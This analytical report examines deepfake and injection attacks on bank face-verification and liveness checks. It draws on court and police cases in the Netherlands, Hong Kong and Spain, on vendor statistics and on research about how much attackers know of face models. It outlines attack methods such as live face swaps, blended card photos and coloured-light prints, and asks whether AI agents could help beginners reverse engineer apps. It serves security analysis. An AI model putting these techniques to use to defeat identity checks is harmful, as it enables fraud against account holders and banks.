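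The man claimed that he had downloaded the files only after 28 September 2025, months after the bank began investigating. If so, he may have opened the earlier accounts without the Jumio method. In March 2026, the court ordered a further examination of the phone to establish when and how the files got there (Security.NL, *Rechtbank wil extra onderzoek naar oplichting van bank met deepfake-technologie*).

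The court ordered him to pay the bank more than €13,000. Other criminals used the accounts to defraud people by posing as bank staff, and that sum does not include their victims' losses. The case began when the bank noticed that one account had been opened with a woman's passport and a man's selfie.

Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank* reported that, according to prosecutors, somebody had "injected" false biometric data into a system to gain access to "secured information or locations". This sounds more like a general definition than a finding about this case, which didn't involve locations. The blended selfies existed only as digital pictures, so injection is likely, but the man could also have displayed them on a screen in front of a camera.

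### Forged cards in Hong Kong

Hong Kong police have described several groups that opened bank accounts with lost or stolen identity cards. In an April 2025 case, the group put a new face on the card and uploaded a selfie of the scammer, according to the newspaper report in the AI Incident Database's *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* (2025). The selfie could be a genuine picture of a live person, in which case a liveness check would not detect the fraud, because the forgery was in the card photo that the selfie was compared with.

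Submitting the forged card could count as injection under NIST's broad definition, but nobody has shown that the scammer replaced the sample from the camera, as the narrower ISO definition requires.

Half of the 30 successful applications used a card photo that blended two faces. In the other half, the group had replaced the photo with one of the scammer, which did not require artificial intelligence. Police did not report how many applications of each kind failed, so it is impossible to tell which method worked better.

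| Case | Applications | Accepted | Loans and card spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier case with a face-swap program | Up to 90, for loans | 4 | HK$200,000 |
| April 2025 | 44, for accounts | 30 | HK$860,000 |
| October 2025 | 23, for accounts | 19 | About HK$220,000 |

The October figures come from The Standard's *Police dismantle AI driven fraud syndicate arresting 22*, and the method was similar to April's. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program* reports that the group in the earliest case used a face-swapping program during the face check itself, which makes injection more likely. The low success rate is weak evidence about the face check, because a lender can refuse a loan for many other reasons, and the same group opened 54 bank accounts.

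The October case also shows that a loss figure can mislead. The Standard describes about HK$190 million as proceeds of the scheme, but the Hong Kong government's *Measures to tackle identity theft of members of public*, a June 2026 written reply to a legislator, gives that as the amount that passed through accounts held by "stooges", people who let criminals use their accounts. The loans and credit cards obtained with forged identities came to less than one eight-hundredth of that amount.

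None of the police accounts mentions any knowledge of the face model or explains how the groups were discovered. A scammer could have worked out this method just by reading the app's instructions to submit a card and a selfie.

In the April and October cases together, the banks and payment platforms accepted 49 of 67 applications (73 per cent), although the government said in its reply that the banks' existing measures are effective. Police are more likely to investigate groups that have succeeded, so this rate can't be generalised to all forged applications. Hong Kong plans to start testing a stronger check in 2026, which reads the card's chip and compares the data with immigration records. Replacing the photo on the front of the card would then no longer help the attacker, who would need a selfie that matches the real holder.

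### A live face swap in Spain

In August 2026, Spanish police reported the arrest of a man in Murcia who had allegedly tried to obtain digital certificates in other people's names. These certificates let their holders sign documents online. According to Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster's cover* (2026), he appeared in video calls with a forged identity card while software replaced his face with the one on the card.

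The face swap fits the definition of an injection attack because the software changed the picture after the webcam had captured it. The card was a physical forgery that the attacker held up to the real camera. He had arranged coloured lights to imitate the security features of a genuine card, so he knew what the certificate company looked for. It is unclear whether a face-matching model was involved. If employees compared the faces by eye, there was no model for him to know about or probe.

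Police accuse him of 38 attempts in the names of more than 30 people, but have not disclosed how many succeeded, where he got the victims' details or whether anybody lost money. The company reported a series of suspicious requests, and during one call the face swap failed for a moment and showed his real face.

In a case from the Indian state of Gujarat, the accused made videos of victims blinking and played them on screens during official identity checks, according to NDTV's *Gemini To Meta*. This was a presentation attack rather than an injection attack, because the real camera recorded the screen. It allegedly let the accused change the phone numbers linked to victims' national identity records, receive the victims' one-time passwords and open bank accounts.

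### What official figures count

No official source in these countries publishes a count of injection attacks. Hong Kong's police keep no breakdown of identity misuse by method. The city's monetary authority and credit reference agencies keep no statistics on how suspected identity theft affects credit records.

US banks must report suspicious activity to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office. FinCEN received more reports of suspected deepfakes beginning in 2023, particularly of fraudulent identity documents, according to America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN issues alert on deepfakes targeting financial institutions*. The banks' suspicions may be wrong, and a case involving a forged document may not involve a false selfie.

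A November alert from FinCEN (2024) asked banks to mark reports of deepfake fraud with the key term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD", as quoted in American Banker's *Treasury warns banks deepfake fraud is on the rise*. The term makes these reports easier to find and count, but it covers every kind of deepfake fraud, so even a complete count would not separate a video injected into an app from a forged driving licence.

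Interpol's even broader figures show that AI played a part in 55 per cent of cybercrimes reported in Africa in 2025, and that deepfake incidents there rose sevenfold between the second and fourth quarters of 2024, according to Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* (2026). The first figure would include, for example, a fraudulent email written by a chatbot. The same article cites a survey in which 12 per cent of US fraud victims in 2025 had noticed a deepfake or other use of AI. Surveys of victims are a poor way to find injection attacks, because someone whose identity is used to open an account never sees the fake video.

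### What companies count

Companies that sell identity checks and fraud detection publish much larger numbers. The security company Group-IB recorded 8,065 injection attempts against the liveness checks of one financial institution between January and August 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud*. That is about 33 a day and more than a hundred times the number of applications in Hong Kong's April and October cases combined.

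The police count applications they can connect with the people they arrested, while Group-IB counts attempts, regardless of who made them. One person who tries again after every rejection can make dozens of attempts. To judge how common attacks are, a bank would also need to know how many genuine applications the institution received. If there were 800,000, about one in a hundred applications was an attack, and if there were 8 million, about one in a thousand.

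Group-IB's *Deepfake Fraud* describes an earlier investigation in which the company identified more than 1,100 attempts to get loans from an Indonesian client. The attackers got victims' identity documents through malware, social media and the dark web. They altered the clothing and hairstyle in the document photo, perhaps so that it would pass for a new selfie, and submitted the result. Group-IB reports that this defeated the client's checks, but the number of successes and the amount of money lost cannot be inferred from the number of attempts.

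The client's app already had protections against simulated phones and tampering with its code, according to OODAloop's *Now AI Can Bypass Biometric Banking Security*. The attackers evidently bypassed them. They may have studied the app themselves or bought a tool from someone who had.

Other companies publish growth rates. Entrust, an identity verification company, found that deepfake detections rose 165 per cent in a year, according to CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver's Licenses Are Targeted* (2026). The number of detections depends on both the number of attacks and the share the detector catches. Suppose there were 1,000 attacks in the first year and the detector caught 40 per cent. The table shows two ways detections could then rise by 165 per cent.

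| | First year | Second year: more attacks, same detector | Second year: slightly more attacks, better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 2,650 | 1,325 |
| Detected | 400 | 1,060 | 1,060 |
| Missed | 600 | 1,590 | 265 |

The number of missed attacks more than doubles in one case and falls by more than half in the other. The company cannot tell from its detections which happened, because it has no record of the attacks its detector missed. Some of these are discovered later, when a bank investigates an unpaid loan, but by then the recording may be gone, or nobody may look at it again. A growing customer base would also raise the count, as would false alarms if the company counts every flagged session as an attack.

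A percentage increase also doesn't show how many attempts there were at the start. BetaNews' *Deepfake fraud attempts grow over 2,000 percent* reports a rise of at least 21-fold, which could be from 10 attempts to 210 or from 10,000 to 210,000. The article distinguishes presentation attacks from injection attacks, but its other headline figure, that 42.5 per cent of fraud attempts detected in the financial sector involve AI, includes both kinds of attack and many other kinds of fraud.

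These companies earn more when banks worry about deepfakes. iProov (2026) wrote on its website in April that the man in the Dutch case was guilty, while the court was still waiting for the examination of his phone. The court later convicted him. The commercial interest is a reason to ask how a company arrived at a number, but it does not make the number false. Companies that process millions of checks also see attacks that never reach the police.

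### What the attackers knew

In nearly all these cases the attacker either had a picture of the victim, usually from an identity document, or replaced the picture on the document with their own. None of the published accounts mentions similarity scores, a surrogate model or access to a face model's weights.

The attackers also made few attempts per victim. In Spain, they made 38 attempts in more than 30 names, or about 1.2 per name. The Hong Kong group of April 2025 made 44 applications with at least 21 cards, or about two per card. An application can include several selfies, so the number of submissions may have been higher. Even so, a limit of five failed attempts per person would probably not have stopped the attackers in either case.

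The attackers knew about the procedure or the product, such as the movements a check requires, the features of a genuine card or which platform was easiest to get past. In a press release carried by Context.ph (2025), iProov described a more systematic approach, reporting that a criminal group it calls Grey Nickel had been choosing systems whose liveness check relies on a single picture. An attacker can often find out whether a check works this way by opening the app. However, iProov sells liveness checks, and no police force or court has confirmed its account.

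Much of the technical knowledge may lie with people who sell tools but never attack a bank themselves. In March 2026, police in the Chinese city of Qingdao broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 videos of moving faces for other criminals, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026). Biometric Update's *New deepfake tool shows why face alone is no longer proof* describes a program for swapping faces during live checks. The buyer of such a program needs to know almost nothing about the verifier, and the article argues that a method that defeats one check often works on others from similar suppliers.

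The sellers could study part of a verifier in detail. Trend Micro's *AI vs AI* points out that some providers store small models on the customer's phone, where anyone can examine them. The models it gives as examples detect whether a face is present and which way it is turned, but do not decide whether two faces match. Biometric Update reports that Ingenium's Chris Allgrove said most injection attacks target Android devices. This again suggests that attackers choose their targets by how easily they can control the device.

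The lack of evidence for attacks on the face model itself is only weak evidence that they do not happen. A prosecutor does not need to find out how somebody else developed the software to prove that the defendant opened accounts in other people's names. Banks have good reasons not to publish which weakness a criminal used. The attackers in the Dutch and Spanish cases were caught after visible mistakes (a man's selfie with a woman's passport and a face swap that failed on camera). Attackers who avoid such mistakes are less likely to appear in the records.

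An investigator with the accepted picture could compare it with the victim's photograph on several face recognition models to help distinguish such an attack from a face swap. The faces that Razzhigaev and colleagues reconstructed matched the victim much better on the attacked model than on FaceNet, whereas a good face swap should match on both because it looks like the victim. None of the published accounts mentions anyone making this comparison.

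## The dispute over what real attackers know

Researchers disagree about how much a real attacker would know and whether it matters. Some think that most experiments give the attacker scores and attempts that a deployed system would refuse. Others think the experiments assume too little knowledge, because suppliers' names are public and insiders exist. A third group argues that attackers don't need to understand the model when they can steal a photograph or exploit the app. A fourth view, based on a survey of people in the industry, is that an attack's danger depends on how easy it is to launch and hardly at all on how hard it is to notice.

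### Scores that customers never see

Two papers released in the same month by one research group, with two authors in common, seem to contradict each other. Paik and Hwang write that the NIST and ISO/IEC standards often treat insider access to scores as unrealistic. Kim and colleagues use the word "practical" for their attack, which needs 100 scores against the victim's enrolled face.

The papers place the attacker at different points in the same system. Suppose a bank pays a cloud company to compare faces. The bank's server sends the customer's selfie to the company, receives a confidence score, and tells the customer's phone only "accept" or "reject". Kim and colleagues' attacker queries the cloud company's service and sees the score, while Paik and Hwang's attacker holds the phone and sees only the decision.

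Kim and colleagues call their attack "practical" mainly because it needs fewer submissions. Earlier attacks needed thousands, and suppliers limit submissions and charge for them. An outsider would still need a way to get the supplier to compare a picture with the face that the bank enrolled, and according to Paik and Hwang, only an authorised party such as the bank can request that.

An attacker who opened their own account with the supplier would have to upload the victim's photograph, and someone who has the photograph doesn't need to reconstruct the face. The reconstruction attack therefore helps people who can trigger comparisons with a face they cannot see. These could include a developer, a contractor or a thief with the bank's access credentials, or an outsider if the app passed the comparison score on to the phone.

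Evidence about AI systems in general supports the view that research credits attackers with too much knowledge. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who build or run such systems for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Only 4.1 per cent reported that outsiders had the access needed for a white-box attack on a model's inputs, compared with 34.6 per cent for a black-box attack. The researchers also asked how many inputs an outsider may submit, and compared the answers with the number that 11 published black-box attacks require.

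| Inputs an outsider may submit | Share of respondents | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 per cent | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5 per cent | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8 per cent | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4 per cent | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1 per cent | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6 per cent | |
| No answer | 19.1 per cent | |

Few systems set their query limit at the number most of the attacks need. These attacks would fail on systems with strict limits and have more than enough queries on systems with no limit. Judged by query count alone, an attack that needs 100 submissions would be possible on about 29 per cent of the systems.

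That figure is weak evidence about banks, because only 13 of the respondents (4.8 per cent) worked in finance and insurance. The survey also did not separate systems that return a score from those that return only a decision, which is the point on which the two papers differ.

*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* makes a similar criticism of research on attacks against image classifiers. Published studies report success rates above 95 per cent with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the paper finds such attacks less effective against real cloud services and attributes the difference to common mistakes in how researchers evaluate them.

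Even when a bank hides the score from its customers, service developers may see the raw results the supplier returns, as Kim and colleagues point out. A developer may have easier ways to rob a customer, such as changing the phone number on the account. But some employees may be able to do little more than request comparisons, and a hundred scores would be useful to them.

Limits on attempts usually apply to each account rather than each attacker, so someone who reaches the limit on one account can move to another. The objection that studies make generous assumptions about attackers is therefore convincing when an outsider wants one particular account, but weaker when the attacker is an insider or will accept any account.

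### What anyone can buy or download

Paik and Hwang's assumptions lend support to both sides of this argument. Their attacker gets no scores for the victim but has access to the same commercial service as the target, which earlier studies of master faces had left out. Anyone can buy that access, and the supplier's name is often public.

Attackers can get hold of software just as easily. Nearly all the Android apps with server-side face checks that Zhang and colleagues found used one of 14 ready-made libraries, and anyone can download an app and study it. Models also have common origins. In Grosse and colleagues' 2023 survey, 48.1 per cent of respondents adapted a model that someone else had trained, and only 24.3 per cent said they used no third-party model. An attacker may therefore be able to obtain the original model, even if the operator keeps the adapted version secret.

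*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies an insider who needs no technical access. The insider enrols while wearing a specially designed patch on the face. Face models rely heavily on a small set of features, and the patch supplies them, so anyone who later wears the same patch can pass as the insider. Chen and colleagues tested the attack on six face models, five commercial services and three devices. They report success rates of up to 100 per cent, including against devices with a liveness check, but these maximum rates may not be typical.

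This is a presentation attack, because the patch goes in front of the real camera. It opens only the doors that the insider could already open. The attack is a serious problem for a university that wants to know who is in its buildings. It matters less to a bank customer whose account a stranger wants to enter, although the "stooges" in Hong Kong show that criminals also use borrowed accounts.

When nobody can be sure what an attacker knows, security engineers assume that the attacker has read the design, and they make security depend on something small that the owner can keep secret and replace. This rule, now applied to systems of every kind, comes from the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands, so long as the key stayed secret. An operator who follows the rule would test a verifier against attackers who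 know the model, and would treat any ignorance of it as extra protection.

A face, however, makes a poor key because people show it to everybody and cannot change it. A verifier that must stay secure when its design is known has to rely on something else, such as a cryptographic key in a registered phone or a challenge that nobody can predict. WeChat's final repair took the second approach by protecting the randomness of its colour sequence.

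The "too little access" view is weak mainly because full knowledge of the matching model seems to help an attacker so little. Paik and Hwang also tested master faces on the model they had used to make them, so this attacker had the weights. With thirty tries at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the faces matched 0.417 per cent of the people in CASIA-WebFace, or about one in 240. On Amazon's service, with bought scores and no weights, the attack matched about one in 650. Either attacker would almost certainly fail against a chosen victim, whereas someone who has a good photograph of the victim will usually match at once, even without knowing anything about the model.

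Kerckhoffs's rule is sound advice for a designer, who has to prepare for the worst. It doesn't predict what attackers will bother to learn.

### Cheaper ways in

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers make little effort to learn about the systems they target. A gradient shows how small changes to an input would change a model's output, and calculating one directly requires the model's weights. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples.

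They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fraudulent websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. Most looked unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old evasion techniques.

This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but it can't rule out sophisticated ones, because the researchers looked only at pages that left the detector uncertain. A page optimised so well that the detector classified it as harmless with high confidence would not have been in the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides by asking again whether real attackers compute gradients, and they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

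Later papers have repeated the claim without testing it again. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of evidence and adds that the most practical attacks in that field are blind changes that require neither queries nor knowledge of the model.

The economic argument is stronger than the search for incidents. Apruzzese and colleagues expect a criminal to choose the cheapest route that works. At the Amazon rate above, thirty master faces match 0.153 per cent of people, so the attacker needs about

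30 / 0.00153 ≈ 20,000

submissions for each match, and every one of them has to pass the liveness check. With a stolen photograph, one or two submissions may be enough. Unless a photograph costs thousands of times as much as a submission, a thief should buy the photograph.

Researchers rarely calculate what an attack would cost. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time. Paik and Hwang give a price for the calls to Amazon's service, but not for the work of the specialists who designed the attack.

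A 2021 contest shows why working time matters. Entrants had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal with little time might well prefer the third-place team's method.

Surveys of practitioners point to the same conclusion, though none focuses on identity checks. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found that attacks on models do happen, through both manipulated inputs and manipulated training data. But respondents seemed more worried about ordinary security problems, such as poor access control. Those who dismissed an attack on a model as irrelevant often did so because the way they used the model made the attack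 infeasible.

The most recent survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), adds almost nothing. It had 12 respondents, some recruited through a conference in 2023. Respondents with a security background were more concerned about attacks on models, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. The paper's text and table contradict each other on whether education or work experience is linked to concern about privacy.

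A lack of reports from practitioners also may not mean that attacks are rare. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations, most of which lacked the means to detect attacks on their models or respond to them. A company that cannot recognise such an attack will not report it, and the attack won't reach an incident database either.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from a list kept by the American research organisation MITRE, for reasons they might pose little risk. In some cases, academics attacked a real product without malice, and it isn't clear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have got a real criminal what they wanted. These objections have less force for identity checks. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues had no criminal intent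 either, but criminals have an obvious motive to open a bank account in somebody else's name.

Better liveness checks could make knowledge of the model more valuable. A stolen photograph gets past the matcher, so thieves have no reason to study it. A fake also has to fool the liveness check, but ordinary face-swapping software has often been good enough to do that. If suppliers learn to reject those swaps and apps stop letting attackers replace the face after the check, a criminal would have to find out what the detector reacts to, and its weights or scores would be worth paying for. Li and colleagues had a small advantage of this kind because the services they tested reported which check had rejected a fake.

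I expect this to happen only where the other routes become harder too. A perfect liveness check at one bank would not have stopped the man in Nanjing, who tried many platforms until he found a weak one, or the groups in Hong Kong, which changed the photograph on the identity card.

### Easy to launch or hard to see

Research on adversarial examples has traditionally favoured changes that people cannot notice. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, think this is the wrong priority, because nobody watches the camera at an unattended door and an attack there can be conspicuous. In their attack, AdvColor, the attacker holds a printed photograph of the victim up to the camera under coloured light. AdvColor is a presentation attack, but the argument that attacks are easier when they don't have to go unnoticed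 applies equally to injection.

The light and tripod cost less than 38 dollars. The targeted liveness model accepted 7 per cent of the printed photographs under normal light and 96 per cent under coloured light in the best arrangement. The overall success rate against the liveness check, quality check and face match together was 88 per cent.

The attack is easy to carry out but was hard to develop, because the program needed an average of 24,315 accept-or-reject answers per picture to find colours that still worked when the angle and brightness changed. Attackers can reuse the colours afterwards, but the success rate varies with the arrangement of light and camera. The best of three ready-made colours had an overall success rate of 87 per cent in one arrangement and 42 per cent in another.

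Commercial products did much better. Cao and colleagues photographed prints under randomly chosen colours of light and submitted 500 valid pictures to two companies' liveness checks, which accepted 10.6 and 3.2 per cent. The researchers give no figure for the same prints under normal light, so the colours may have contributed little. Valid pictures are those that reached the liveness model, and one product often refused pictures taken in coloured light before that stage.

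The second half of the study is a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Cao and colleagues recruited adults from the United States, China and Australia who worked in industry, and paid each 20 dollars for a questionnaire of up to 30 minutes. The number of respondents is 40 in the text, but every column in the participant table adds up to 50. The percentages also fit 50, since 78 per cent of 40 would be 31.2 people. Thirty-nine of the 50 were algorithm or testing engineers, and 10 were managers.

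Respondents saw examples of attacks, with descriptions and success rates, and compared attacks that make tiny changes to pixels with ones that use visible patches, colours or light.

| Opinion | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Visible attacks are more harmful in practice | 78 per cent |
| Visible attacks are easier to carry out | 98 per cent |
| AdvColor is the easiest to carry out | 96 per cent |
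| Cheap equipment makes an attack more threatening | 100 per cent |
| A low requirement for knowledge makes it more threatening | 70 per cent |
| Customers have already reported problems with attacks | 50 per cent |

These answers support the claim that people in the industry worry about cheap attacks, but the survey's design made them likely. The researchers chose the examples, supplied the success rates and included their own attack, designed to be cheap and simple. All respondents claimed some familiarity with adversarial attacks, which would be surprising among people recruited on a general marketplace, and the payment gave them a reason to claim it. The last row is ambiguous because the main text refers to reports of visible attacks, while the appendix refers to adversarial attacks in general.

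An attack that is easy to launch still depends on someone's knowledge. Somebody has to supply the 24,315 answers or spend weeks studying an app before a layperson can use the result. The student in Changsha knew nothing about the face check that his program defeated, but the program's author presumably did. Visibility also still matters wherever a person looks at the pictures. The Spanish suspect's face swap, for example, failed during a call.

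### The assumptions side by side

The next table compares the attackers in the main studies with those in the police and court cases.

| Attacker | Feedback | Tries | Surrogate | Victim's image | Route of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paik and Hwang | Accept or reject | 5 to 30 per victim, plus about 98,000 calls to a bought service | Own model and the target's supplier | None | Picture sent straight to the matcher |
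| Kim and colleagues | Similarity scores | 100 per victim | Open face model | None | Picture sent straight to the matcher |
| Zhao and colleagues | Accept or reject | No fixed limit | None | None | Template or raw sample sent past the sensor |
| Li and colleagues | Separate results for each check | Several videos per photograph | None | One photograph | File sent to a service, or video in place of the camera's |
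| Zhang and colleagues | The app's normal responses | Not reported | None | One photograph | Data changed inside the app or on the way to the server |
| Cao and colleagues | Accept or reject | About 24,000 per picture to find a colour | None | Printed photograph | Real camera |
| Recorded attackers | Mostly accept or reject | One or two applications per identity in Spain and Hong Kong | None mentioned | Stolen photograph or identity document | Injected video, forged document or unknown |

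The recorded attackers most resemble those studied by Li and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, who start with a photograph of the victim and try to get past the liveness check or the app. The studies in which the attacker needs scores, a surrogate or a great many tries are the ones that provide no photograph. Much of the disagreement about black-box access is therefore about whether the attacker has a photograph, because an attacker with one has no use for most of the information the matcher could reveal.

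### AI agents and the attacker's skill

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could change who is able to launch these attacks. Their results on company networks cannot show whether they will, because breaking into a network mostly means finding and exploiting software flaws, while an attack on an identity check may also require control of a phone, a convincing video and a victim's documents.

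An AI agent is most likely to help with studying the app. Zhang and colleagues' attacks needed only cheap materials but a good deal of reverse engineering, so an agent that could do that part would remove the main obstacle for a beginner. It would be less useful to someone who buys a finished program, as the student in Changsha did. The Dutch defendant asked ChatGPT how to get around banks' identity checks, but that doesn't show that the answers reduced the skill he needed.

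A direct test would give the same test app to beginners and experts, with and without an agent, and compare how many get a sample accepted and how long they take. Laboratories could express the result in the points they already use. If an agent let a proficient person do what used to require an expert in both phases, the rating under the ISO draft would fall by five points, before counting any time saved.
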